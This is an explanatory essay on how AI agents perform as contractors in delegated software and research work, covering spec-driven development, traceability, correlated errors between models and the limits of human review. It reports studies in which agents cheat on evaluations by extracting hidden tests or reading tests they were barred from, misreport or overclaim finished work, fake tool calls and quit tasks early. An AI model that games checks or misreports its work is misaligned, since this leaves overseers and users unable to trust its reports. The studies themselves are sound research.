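*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines a request that was much harder to turn into a test. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, computing power for experiments, and subagents. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

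They scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways of detecting a change in data, failed, and wrote a paper concluding that no such method existed.

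The agents' own reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper and judged it as a referee would, had never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper was accurate but no longer answered the question. One agent declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, with more than half its budget unspent.

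Both agents also lost track of explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. The orchestrators did better at checking facts. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents misreported results. The orchestrator had been told to double-check the subagents' work, and it caught all five.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. The core team also discloses that it already thought runaway self-improvement by AI was unlikely soon. But repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

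### How much survives each step

Few experiments measure how an instruction changes as it passes through several agents, and they disagree. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had AI models relay a brief containing twelve facts through six agents, each seeing only the previous agent's message. A strong model preserved at least 97 percent of the facts in all five message formats, while a very small one kept between 61 and 82 percent. Even at 97 percent, more than a quarter of the briefs would arrive with at least one fact missing if facts dropped out independently.

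Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chain. The error survived to the end in 83 to 100 percent of cases, as expected, since nothing else in the message could reveal the right name. A later stage can also notice an error without fixing it. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that when a later stage rejected an earlier answer, its replacement was wrong 53 to 94 percent of the time.

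An orchestrator has to transform a brief, though, which is harder than copying it. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages, and attributes the difference to stages that transform the content.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured that kind of loss in *The Decomposition Tax*. They split mathematics problems into stages, such as listing the quantities, planning and calculating, and varied only whether later stages could see the original problem. The results below are for Gemma 3 12B, the model with the largest loss.

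| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One call to the model, no division | 79.5% |
| Four stages, each also shown the original problem | 55.5% |
| Four stages, each shown only the previous message | 15.0% |

On this benchmark, 17 of the 20 models tested did clearly worse without the original problem. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording of one stage's instructions. In a three-stage version, when Gemma 3 listed the quantities without the relationships between them, hiding the problem lowered its score by 36.5 points. When it was told to keep the relationships, the drop was only 7 points. The rescue aircraft's specifications have the same weakness, since 2 kilometres and 250 km/h are of little use without the formula that connects them.

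Rong He estimated from records of real use that about one brief in sixteen led to work that missed its target. If each of the three subagents started three more, the checkout request would need 12 briefs, and at that rate the chance that all 12 stayed on target is about 47 percent. The one-in-sixteen estimate relies mainly on one framework. The same paper also estimates that each extra level keeps only about 54 percent of what the agents find. This second estimate is weaker because it counts a search result as lost if the agent's next message doesn't mention it, and the agent may have ignored that result for good reason.

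The same problem is more severe in longer chains. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a run in which each agent had to copy the user's request into the next agent's brief, and after dozens of delegations two of the user's instructions had disappeared. Passing down the whole conversation avoids the copying, but *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) found that some smaller models then act on conclusions the parent agent has already abandoned.

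This is thin evidence on how many levels a team of agents should have. Bu and colleagues used models no larger than 24 billion parameters on problems with known answers, Zeng tested copying, and Rong He calculated the effect of depth from a model without varying depth. None of them had a leading 2026 model divide a real request over one, two and three levels and then asked the person who made the request whether the result helped. The results suggest that the number of levels matters less than what each message leaves out. Six careful copies lost almost nothing, while leaving the relationships out of one list lost more than a third of the answers.

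## Requirements practices tried on AI agents

If the briefs agents write omit the purpose of a request, the obvious remedy is to write the request down in full before any agent starts and keep it where every agent can read it. Developers of coding tools have brought back the requirements document to do this. Researchers have also built agents that write trace links, as well as programs that check what one agent hands to the next. Some teams make agents wait for a person's approval. Nearly all the measurements come from software, where a test suite can easily score the result.

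### From a requirement to a task to a test

In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent write a specification together, and agents then work from that document instead of a chat. Amazon's Kiro uses three documents, for requirements, design and tasks. According to *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), GitHub's Spec Kit starts with a "constitution" of rules for the whole project, followed by a specification, a plan and a list of tasks.

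For the online shop whose owner wanted a faster checkout, a specification in Spec Kit's format would contain a user story (a customer wants to pay sooner) and acceptance scenarios, which are concrete cases with a starting point, an action and a result. One scenario might be "Given a customer whose address is new to the shop, when the customer reaches the payment page, then the delivery price appears within half a second." The plan would name the file that calculates the price, an agent's task would be to change that file, and the agent would turn the scenario into a test.

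Storing old prices would fail that test because the address is new. But the scenario covers only the delivery price. No scenario would include the 70 seconds of typing unless somebody asked what customers spend their time on.

Spec-driven development has spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all added since the start of 2025.

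### Whether a specification improves the code

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) wrote specifications in Spec Kit's format for five bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, then removed sections and ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on the different versions. Cutting the specification to a bare user story raised the cost of a run by 29.7 percent on average, but no cut measurably changed how often the agent fixed the bug.

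The experiment had little room to find such a change, because the agent solved four of the five bugs at least 98 percent of the time. It does hint at what agents use. Without the acceptance scenarios, the agent needed 7 percent more turns, while removing the success criteria, which state the same requirement in general terms, had no measurable effect. Smékal's cheapest version on four of the five bugs gave the agent only the raw output of the failing test and the lowest thinking setting. Removing the section on assumptions also made little difference, but tests written for a known fix can't reveal that somebody misunderstood the users.

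A larger experiment did find better results. In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 command-line programs to rebuild from scratch, using only the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. In one arrangement, a single agent explored the program and wrote the code. In the other, a first agent ran the program many times, tried unusual inputs and recorded what happened in a specification, and a second agent wrote the code with access to that specification. Hidden tests then compared the rebuilt program with the original.

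| Model | Tests passed without a specification | Tests passed with one | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56, rising to $3.79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03, rising to $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54, rising to $5.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35, rising to $0.53 |

One of the failures without a specification is a clear example of a missing child requirement. GPT-5.5 read a complete list of a program's function groups at its fourth turn, but never mentioned six of them again and left them out of the finished code, which caused 126 tests to fail.

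The second agent does not always follow the specification. Chen and colleagues examined 50 test failures by hand, and in 52 percent the specification was correct and complete but the code did not follow it. In another 40 percent, the specification omitted the tested behavior, got it wrong or described it too vaguely.

The gain may also come partly from the extra spending. Chen and colleagues point out that the single agents always stopped before using up their budget, so a larger one would not have helped. That is true of an agent working alone, but they didn't try spending the same money on a second agent that reviews the code without a specification. The setting also favours the practice, because the first agent could answer any question about the required behaviour by running the original program. An agent building a new checkout for a shop owner would have no such program to run.

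Two smaller tests had mixed results. *Spec Kit Agents*, by Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), compared Spec Kit's full sequence with direct coding on 32 new features in five software projects. An AI judge scored the code from 1 to 5. The full sequence averaged 3.51 and direct coding 3.46, but the full sequence did worse in two of the five projects.

*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) had agents rebuild one web application. Agents given a specification succeeded after 2, 1 and 1 attempts, and agents given a single prompt after 3, 6 and 8. The gap is large, but the agents with a specification also started from a partly prepared project, which narrowed their task. Adding a hook, a script that enforces the rules while the agent works, made almost no difference (2, 1 and 1 attempts with it, 1, 2 and 1 without). In one run with the hook, the agent opened tests it was not supposed to see and wrote code to match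 them.

Data from real projects agree with the larger experiment but are weaker evidence. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the specifications in 114 open-source projects against an international requirements standard. In the best-scoring third, 11.8 percent of changes were bug fixes, compared with 20.4 percent in the worst third. The best third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, while the worst third had 3. Larger teams probably review more and add more features, and either would lower the share of bug fixes. Claudino and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis, and their findings on bug density were mixed.

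### What developers do with the documents

An old argument between buyers and contractors, over whether a specification should include the design, has returned. The makers of these tools mostly want the specification to state what the software should do and leave the design for later, as William Perry wanted for weapons. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and found that most ordinary users also included the design, particularly where they did not trust the agent to work it out. In a sample from 266 active projects, 77.6 percent of specifications included details of how to build the software.

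Three-quarters of these specifications name functions, files or library versions. Programmers often change these even when the software's behaviour stays the same, so the specifications go out of date sooner. About 82 percent of the specification files had only one recorded change, the one that created them, though the count misses changes made before a file was moved.

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mismatch between a specification and its code. If the specification sets a 30-minute session limit and the agent builds a 60-minute one, the agent has departed from its instructions. If the developers later decide on 60 minutes and nobody updates the specification, the specification is out of date. An automatic check can find the mismatch in both cases, but a person has to decide whether the specification or the code is wrong. The checks are also unreliable when agents run them.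 One tool maker said his worked about half the time.

Nearly all interviewees relied on tests that agents had written, and only some also read the code. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and every test will pass. A few interviewees therefore refused to let an agent review its own work.

Most participants said agents had become more reliable with specifications, but the models had also improved over the same period, and participants could not separate the two effects. One team ran its own comparison and reported two to three times the token use (tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for) and twice the running time. The team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". The Spec Growth Engine repeats a reviewer's complaint that Kiro had turned a minor bug into sixteen acceptance criteria.

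### A link for every requirement

Ordinary specification tools leave most traceability to whoever numbers the requirements. RADIANT (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*) makes agents record traceability links while they build, so nobody has to recover them afterwards with another model.

An engineer first writes the requirements by hand, with one obligation in each statement. Agents then work through four layers. They list the concepts that the requirements mention, define a formal modelling language for such systems, use it to model this particular system, and write a behaviour model, which sets out the system's modes and the rules for moving between them. In every layer, one agent drafts, another checks, and a third links each requirement to the elements it led to. If the draft fails an automatic check, a repair agent corrects it and the check runs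 again, up to a limit.

Wei and colleagues tried this on the safety controller of an unmanned underwater vehicle. The controller sits between the operator and the autopilot and has four modes, including one that slows the vehicle near an obstacle and one that steers it away from a collision. They ran the whole process ten times with each of three AI models and scored the links.

| Layer | Requirements with at least one link | Links that point to something that exists | Agreement with an expert's links (F1) |
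|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.98 or more | 1.00 | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| Modelling language | 0.98 or more | 1.00 | Not reported |
| System model | 0.98 or more | 1.00 | Not reported |
| Behaviour | 0.67 with DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-max | 1.00, 0.97 and 0.73, depending on the model | 1.00, for the 18 rules that change the mode |

The first row has the same flaw as the rescue aircraft's trace matrix. Almost every requirement is linked to a concept and every link has a target, so this layer would pass a check for empty cells, but the links match the expert's only moderately well.

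In the behaviour layer, the missing third consists of requirements that define variables, constants and modes. The minimum safe distance from an obstacle, for example, is one of the controller's constants. If the vehicle's operators decided to double it, the engineers would probably find no link from that requirement to the behaviour that depends on it.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the links could be used to trace the effects of a changed requirement. RADIANT stores a fingerprint of each requirement's text, and when the text no longer matches the fingerprint, it follows the links to list what the change affects. The researchers altered each of 18 requirements in turn, in all ten runs, and the system flagged exactly the right rule every time for all three models.

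This result is less impressive than it sounds because the test used only the 18 requirements behind the 18 mode-changing rules. It covered changes for which links existed and left out the constants. Someone had also already split the controller's broad safety requirements by hand until each rule had its own statement, so the agents had a nearly one-to-one match to record. Fingerprints also detect only changes in wording. If the vehicle moved to murkier water, where its sensors detected obstacles later, the requirements' text would stay the same and RADIANT would flag nothing.

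A comparison with simpler methods is also missing. Wei and colleagues' baseline, a single agent making one attempt at each layer, had no step for writing usable links, so they could compare traceability only qualitatively. The comparison doesn't show whether one agent asked to write links as it went would have done as well as the team.

### Splitting a task until someone can check it

A trace link connects two statements but doesn't specify who must deliver what. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a rule for this called contract-first decomposition, under which an orchestrator may delegate a task only if its result can be verified precisely. *DelegateEval* (2026) restates the rule to say that a task whose result is too subjective or complex to check must be split repeatedly until automated tests, formal proofs or another suitable check can establish that each part is finished. The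 orchestrator would draw up several ways to divide the work, ask the available agents to estimate cost, duration and success, and mark the parts that need a person's judgement.

The rule is a proposal, and the nearest experimental evidence comes from systems that check each stage's output before passing it on, such as RADIANT, which uses checking and repair agents. Adding these agents raised the number of runs in which the software could read Qwen3-max's modelling-language output from none to eight out of ten. DeepSeek-V4 improved from five to ten. The gain matters because the next layer needs readable input.

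However, output in the correct form did not necessarily have accurate content. The checking agents made DeepSeek-V4's list of concepts slightly more accurate but did not improve the other two models' lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a less accurate modelling language with the checking agents than without them, because its agents kept adding things.

Taghavi and Bhavani tested checks on the handovers between Spec Kit's stages. Before each stage, a program collected evidence about the existing code, and afterwards another program confirmed, for example, that the files named in the plan existed. With the checks, the AI judge's average score rose from 3.51 to 3.66. But in 60 blind comparisons covering six of the features, people preferred the results without the checks 19 times and the results with them 8 times, and called 33 ties. Six features are too few to settle which version is better, but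 the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the AI judge's score alone.

Contract-first decomposition can also approve a checkable task that rests on an unexamined assumption, a weakness these experiments could not expose. The delivery-price agent's benchmark was checkable, so an orchestrator following the rule would have approved the task. An assume-guarantee contract would also have listed the agent's assumptions, and "customers share addresses" would have looked odd enough for the orchestrator to check it against the shop's orders.

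An orchestrator that must split work until it is checkable will tend to choose parts that are easy to check. It is more likely to keep "Respond within 3 seconds" than "customers find checkout less tiresome", even if the owner wanted the second. To counter this, the proposal lets the orchestrator mark some parts for human judgement, but how well that works would depend largely on how often the orchestrator did so under time pressure.

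### What kind of improvement it was

The table sorts the controlled comparisons by what improved.

| Practice | Compared with | Measured result | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drawn from an existing program | The same model without one | 2.7 to 7.2 points more tests passed | Verification |
| Full specification of a bug | A bare user story | Same success, about 23 percent cheaper | Cost |
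| Spec Kit's full sequence | Direct coding | 0.05 points higher on a 5-point scale | Verification, barely |
| Checks between Spec Kit's stages | Spec Kit without them | 0.15 points higher, but people preferred it less often | Verification, disputed |
| RADIANT's checking and repair agents | One attempt per layer | Readable output in 8 or 10 runs of 10, up from 0 or 5 | Verification |
| RADIANT's links | No usable baseline | All 18 test changes traced | Record-keeping |

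Good records can still save time. Six engineers took 35 to 62 minutes to trace the effects of one changed requirement by hand, and about a minute to look over RADIANT's answer. Wei and colleagues did not report how accurate either method was on that task. All six engineers started from a finished set of requirements, so the study did not measure the time it takes to find out what people want.

No row in the table concerns validation. The scores came from test suites, file readers, experts' models and a judge with a marking scheme. None of these comparisons had the people who asked for the software use it and decide whether it helped.

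### Asking the user

The simplest form of validation during the work is for the agent to stop and ask, but agents are poor at knowing when to do so. Claudino and colleagues give the example of a request to make a query "fast". A human coworker would want to know how fast and under what load, while an agent may pick an answer and carry on. One developer told them that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't".

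Developers can force an agent to pause for human approval. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions that an agent is asked to follow from controls that it can't bypass, and cites Consort, a system in which people must approve the work at set gates. Spec Kit can also wait for someone to review its plan. Taghavi and Bhavani approved every plan automatically in their experiment, so they tested the documents without human review.

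The best evidence on confirmation therefore comes from Agarwal and colleagues' interviews. In most cases the agent asked questions and wrote a draft, and the developer corrected it. Some found that this helped them decide what they wanted. "Act of authoring a specification clarifies the objective even to yourself," one said. Another read each draft and asked himself whether it was really what he wanted. People also kept changing their intentions as they saw the software work, and a few built a prototype first because they had only a vague idea.

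If the benefit arises that way, the conversation may matter more than the document. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one but withhold it, and the rest write none. If the second group did as well as the first, a short discussion before the work would provide most of the benefit.

Approval takes time, and people often cut it short. Most of the tool users read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Even a tool maker said that when an agent changes a thousand lines at once, "I'm not reading it". Those who read every specification in full mostly worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. Approval without reading creates a record of consent but adds no protection, as with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

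The studies don't measure how much of the user's time confirmation takes or saves, but a rough calculation suggests when it saves time. If one brief in sixteen sends an agent off target, the rate estimated from records of real use, and reading a brief takes two minutes, a person reads for 32 minutes for each bad brief they could catch. Reading every brief saves time only if the reader notices the problem and a bad brief wastes more than 32 minutes of somebody's time.

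A question about the request itself takes the same two minutes and affects every brief below it. For the shop, that question would be "Which part of checkout takes customers longest?" The owner couldn't have answered, because nobody had timed it, but would probably have agreed to spend a day timing customers before any agent worked on the server.

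## Which assumptions fail when the contractors are AI agents

Engineers, buyers and courts developed these practices for people. They assumed that an inspector makes different mistakes from the builder, that a contractor loses money if the work is bad, and that an engineer who records a passed test has run it. None of these assumptions is safe for an agent. But an agent can rebuild a program overnight without reopening a contract, which makes some of the old practices much easier.

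### Checkers that share the builder's mistakes

An AI agent may have no reason to overlook a problem, unlike a Pentagon program office, but two agents can still miss the same one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On a set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even when different companies had built them. A judge that checks answers against its own will therefore approve some wrong ones. Each model used as a judge tended to overestimate the accuracy of models less accurate than itself.

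Programs show the same pattern. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a missile-launch program from one specification, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Many of the faulty programs contained the same error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

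A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct an error that two of the three share. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among three programs gave 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30 percent when one model had written all three. Voting also can't reveal that the specification itself is wrong.

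A reviewer might catch that, but the evidence isn't encouraging. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. For every model, the rejection rate for wrong code was at most about 15 percentage points higher than for correct code. The reviewers might have done better with more information about what the user wanted, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

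Review works better on small, well-defined programming problems. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 71.6 percent of the problems alone, 84.5 percent after reviewing its own drafts and 89.7 percent after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. Most of the gain therefore came from self-review. No reviewer improved Opus 4.7's drafts, and the harmful reviews replaced working code with code that failed.

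Models don't always favour their own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answers and other models' answers of equal quality. To correct for each model's general habits when judging, they also had it choose between two answers written by other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. The stronger models were no fairer than the weaker ones.

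How strict a reviewer is may matter more than whose work it is reviewing. When three agents scored one another's research papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the strictest and the most lenient differed by 2.8 points on average, and each was strict or lenient regardless of whose paper it was scoring. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Self-Attribution Bias*, that models judge work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. A developer can partly address these problems by starting the reviewer in a fresh conversation and first testing it on work already known to be good or bad.

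### A contractor with nothing to lose

A human contractor can stop once they meet the threshold, and if they fall short they can lose their payment or be sued. An agent has no money and can't be sued. If its code doesn't work, the user usually pays for the second attempt. The company selling the agent could take on this risk by charging only for work that the user accepts, which would give it a reason to train better agents. But the agent would still pursue whatever its training rewarded, which may be a high score on a check.

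In June, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes successfully half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On others its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal what the hidden tests checked.

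| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The Navy's minehunter had a similar problem, but its reliability varied sixfold depending on what counted as a failure, while the highest figure here is more than 23 times the lowest. Keeping the tests secret would stop an agent that only writes code to match tests it can see, but it is a weaker defence against a model that looks for the hidden ones.

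METR adds that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might reduce cheating. The rate may also differ on users' work, because these were test tasks.

METR was also a less independent checker than the operational test office. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

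### How far to trust an agent's report

Orchestrators and users mostly rely on agents' own reports of what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 such reports from real programming sessions against records of the agents' actions, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed the code that creates a database's tables, but the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user discovered this only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's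 working time. These figures exclude wrong claims that nobody caught, which may have done more harm.

Long reviews can produce worse reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, twelve models had to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 68 percent of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Four in five of those runs, or more than half of all runs, ended with a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32 percent.

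The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use. They suggest, without testing it, that training rewards reports that look successful. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by rewarding models for admitting failure. In the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, 94 percent of incomplete reviews were still misleading.

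If an agent fills in a trace matrix, a "pass" in the last column is only the agent's claim. A program should fill in that column from a log of the commands the agent actually ran, and the log has to be stored where the agent can't write to it. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

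Agents are fairly good at checking a report against a reliable log. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the records. Its accuracy on faithful reports and its accuracy on unfaithful ones averaged 93 percent. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector did much better than the code reviewers, probably because the log shows whether the agent ran a test but not whether an assumption about the users is true.

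### Where agents make better contractors

Wasting work by changing a requirement matters much less when an agent did the work in an hour. Hiring 69 firms to write the same missile-launch program and discarding 21 of the results would be absurd, but Ron and colleagues could do this with agents. This advantage is limited to software, since the rescue aircraft's fuel tanks cost the same to replace whoever designed them.

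The gain in output from AI tools may also be limited to fairly new software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers adopted AI tools at different times. Those who adopted them produced about 44 percent more changes in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

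Recording trace links also costs much less for an agent than the 1,670 hours of labor estimated earlier for 10,000 links. If an agent writes 50 words for each link while it still has the code in view, the total is roughly 670,000 tokens, or about $17 at $25 per million tokens. Even if the true cost were 50 times higher, it would no longer be a good reason to leave out the rationale or the interview behind a requirement.

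Every level of agents can also receive the full original request. A lens maker four tiers below a rescue service would rarely see what the service asked for, and might not have time to read it. "Make checkout faster for customers" adds five words to a brief. An agent that saw this request beside its target for calculating delivery prices would have some reason to wonder whether real customers share an address. In the decomposition experiments, most models did better when every stage could see the original problem.

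Finally, agents can build several versions for users to try. A shop owner who couldn't describe a better checkout page could probably pick one out of three versions.

### The people who can judge the result

Someone still has to try the three pages, and faster agents don't shorten that testing. Suppose checkout times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, and a new page saves customers 10 seconds on average. To detect that saving with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing it, the owner has to time about 250 customers on each page. A shop with 50 customers a day needs ten days to compare the new page with the old one. Agents could build nine more pages in an afternoon, but testing them would take another 45 days.

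The company that He and colleagues studied reached a limit of this kind in its code reviews. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each completed. By April 2026 changes per developer had roughly doubled. Total changes had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
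|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Given these shares and the growth in the total, the number of changes with no written human comment roughly quadrupled.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should accept this. It predicts that if people insist on checking everything agents write, the review queue will keep growing and they will end up approving changes as a formality. It therefore proposes that agents review one another's code, and that people step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change exceeds a set level of risk.

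The company's experience gives this view some support, because the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as problems that appear only after years of maintenance. The proposal also depends partly on agents flagging their own uncertainty, but in the file-review experiment, agents disclosed the gap in only about one in five incomplete reviews. A fixed rule about risk, such as requiring a person to approve any change to the payment code, seems much safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

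Even a careful code reviewer can't validate the shop's checkout, because only customers can show whether they finish sooner, and only the owner can decide whether the time saved was worthwhile. If agents triple the number of changes, customers and the owner will have to look at a smaller share of them or choose which ones matter.

### What each practice needs

| Practice | What it needs in order to work | Whether agents supply it |
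|---|---|---|
| Tracing every requirement | Somebody who records every link, and true records | They record links very cheaply, but the records are trustworthy only if they come from logs the agents can't alter |
| Specifying performance only | A contractor who knows more than the buyer and pays for failure | They often have the knowledge, but the user pays |
| Independent verification | A checker whose mistakes differ from the builder's | Partly, and more so if a different model does the checking |
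| Contracts that list assumptions | Somebody who doubts the assumptions | They can write the list, but AI reviewers mostly failed to tell wrong code from correct code |
| Testing by the mission | Ordinary users, realistic conditions and a tester free to publish bad results | No, though they can prepare the trial and record it |
| Early versions, revised after use | Cheap rebuilding and feedback from users | They supply cheap rebuilding, mainly for newer software, but not the feedback |
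| Change impact analysis | Current links, and somebody who notices that the need has changed | They can keep the links current, but the tested system noticed only changes in wording |
| Approval by the user | A user with time to look at the work | No, and they increase the amount of work to look at |
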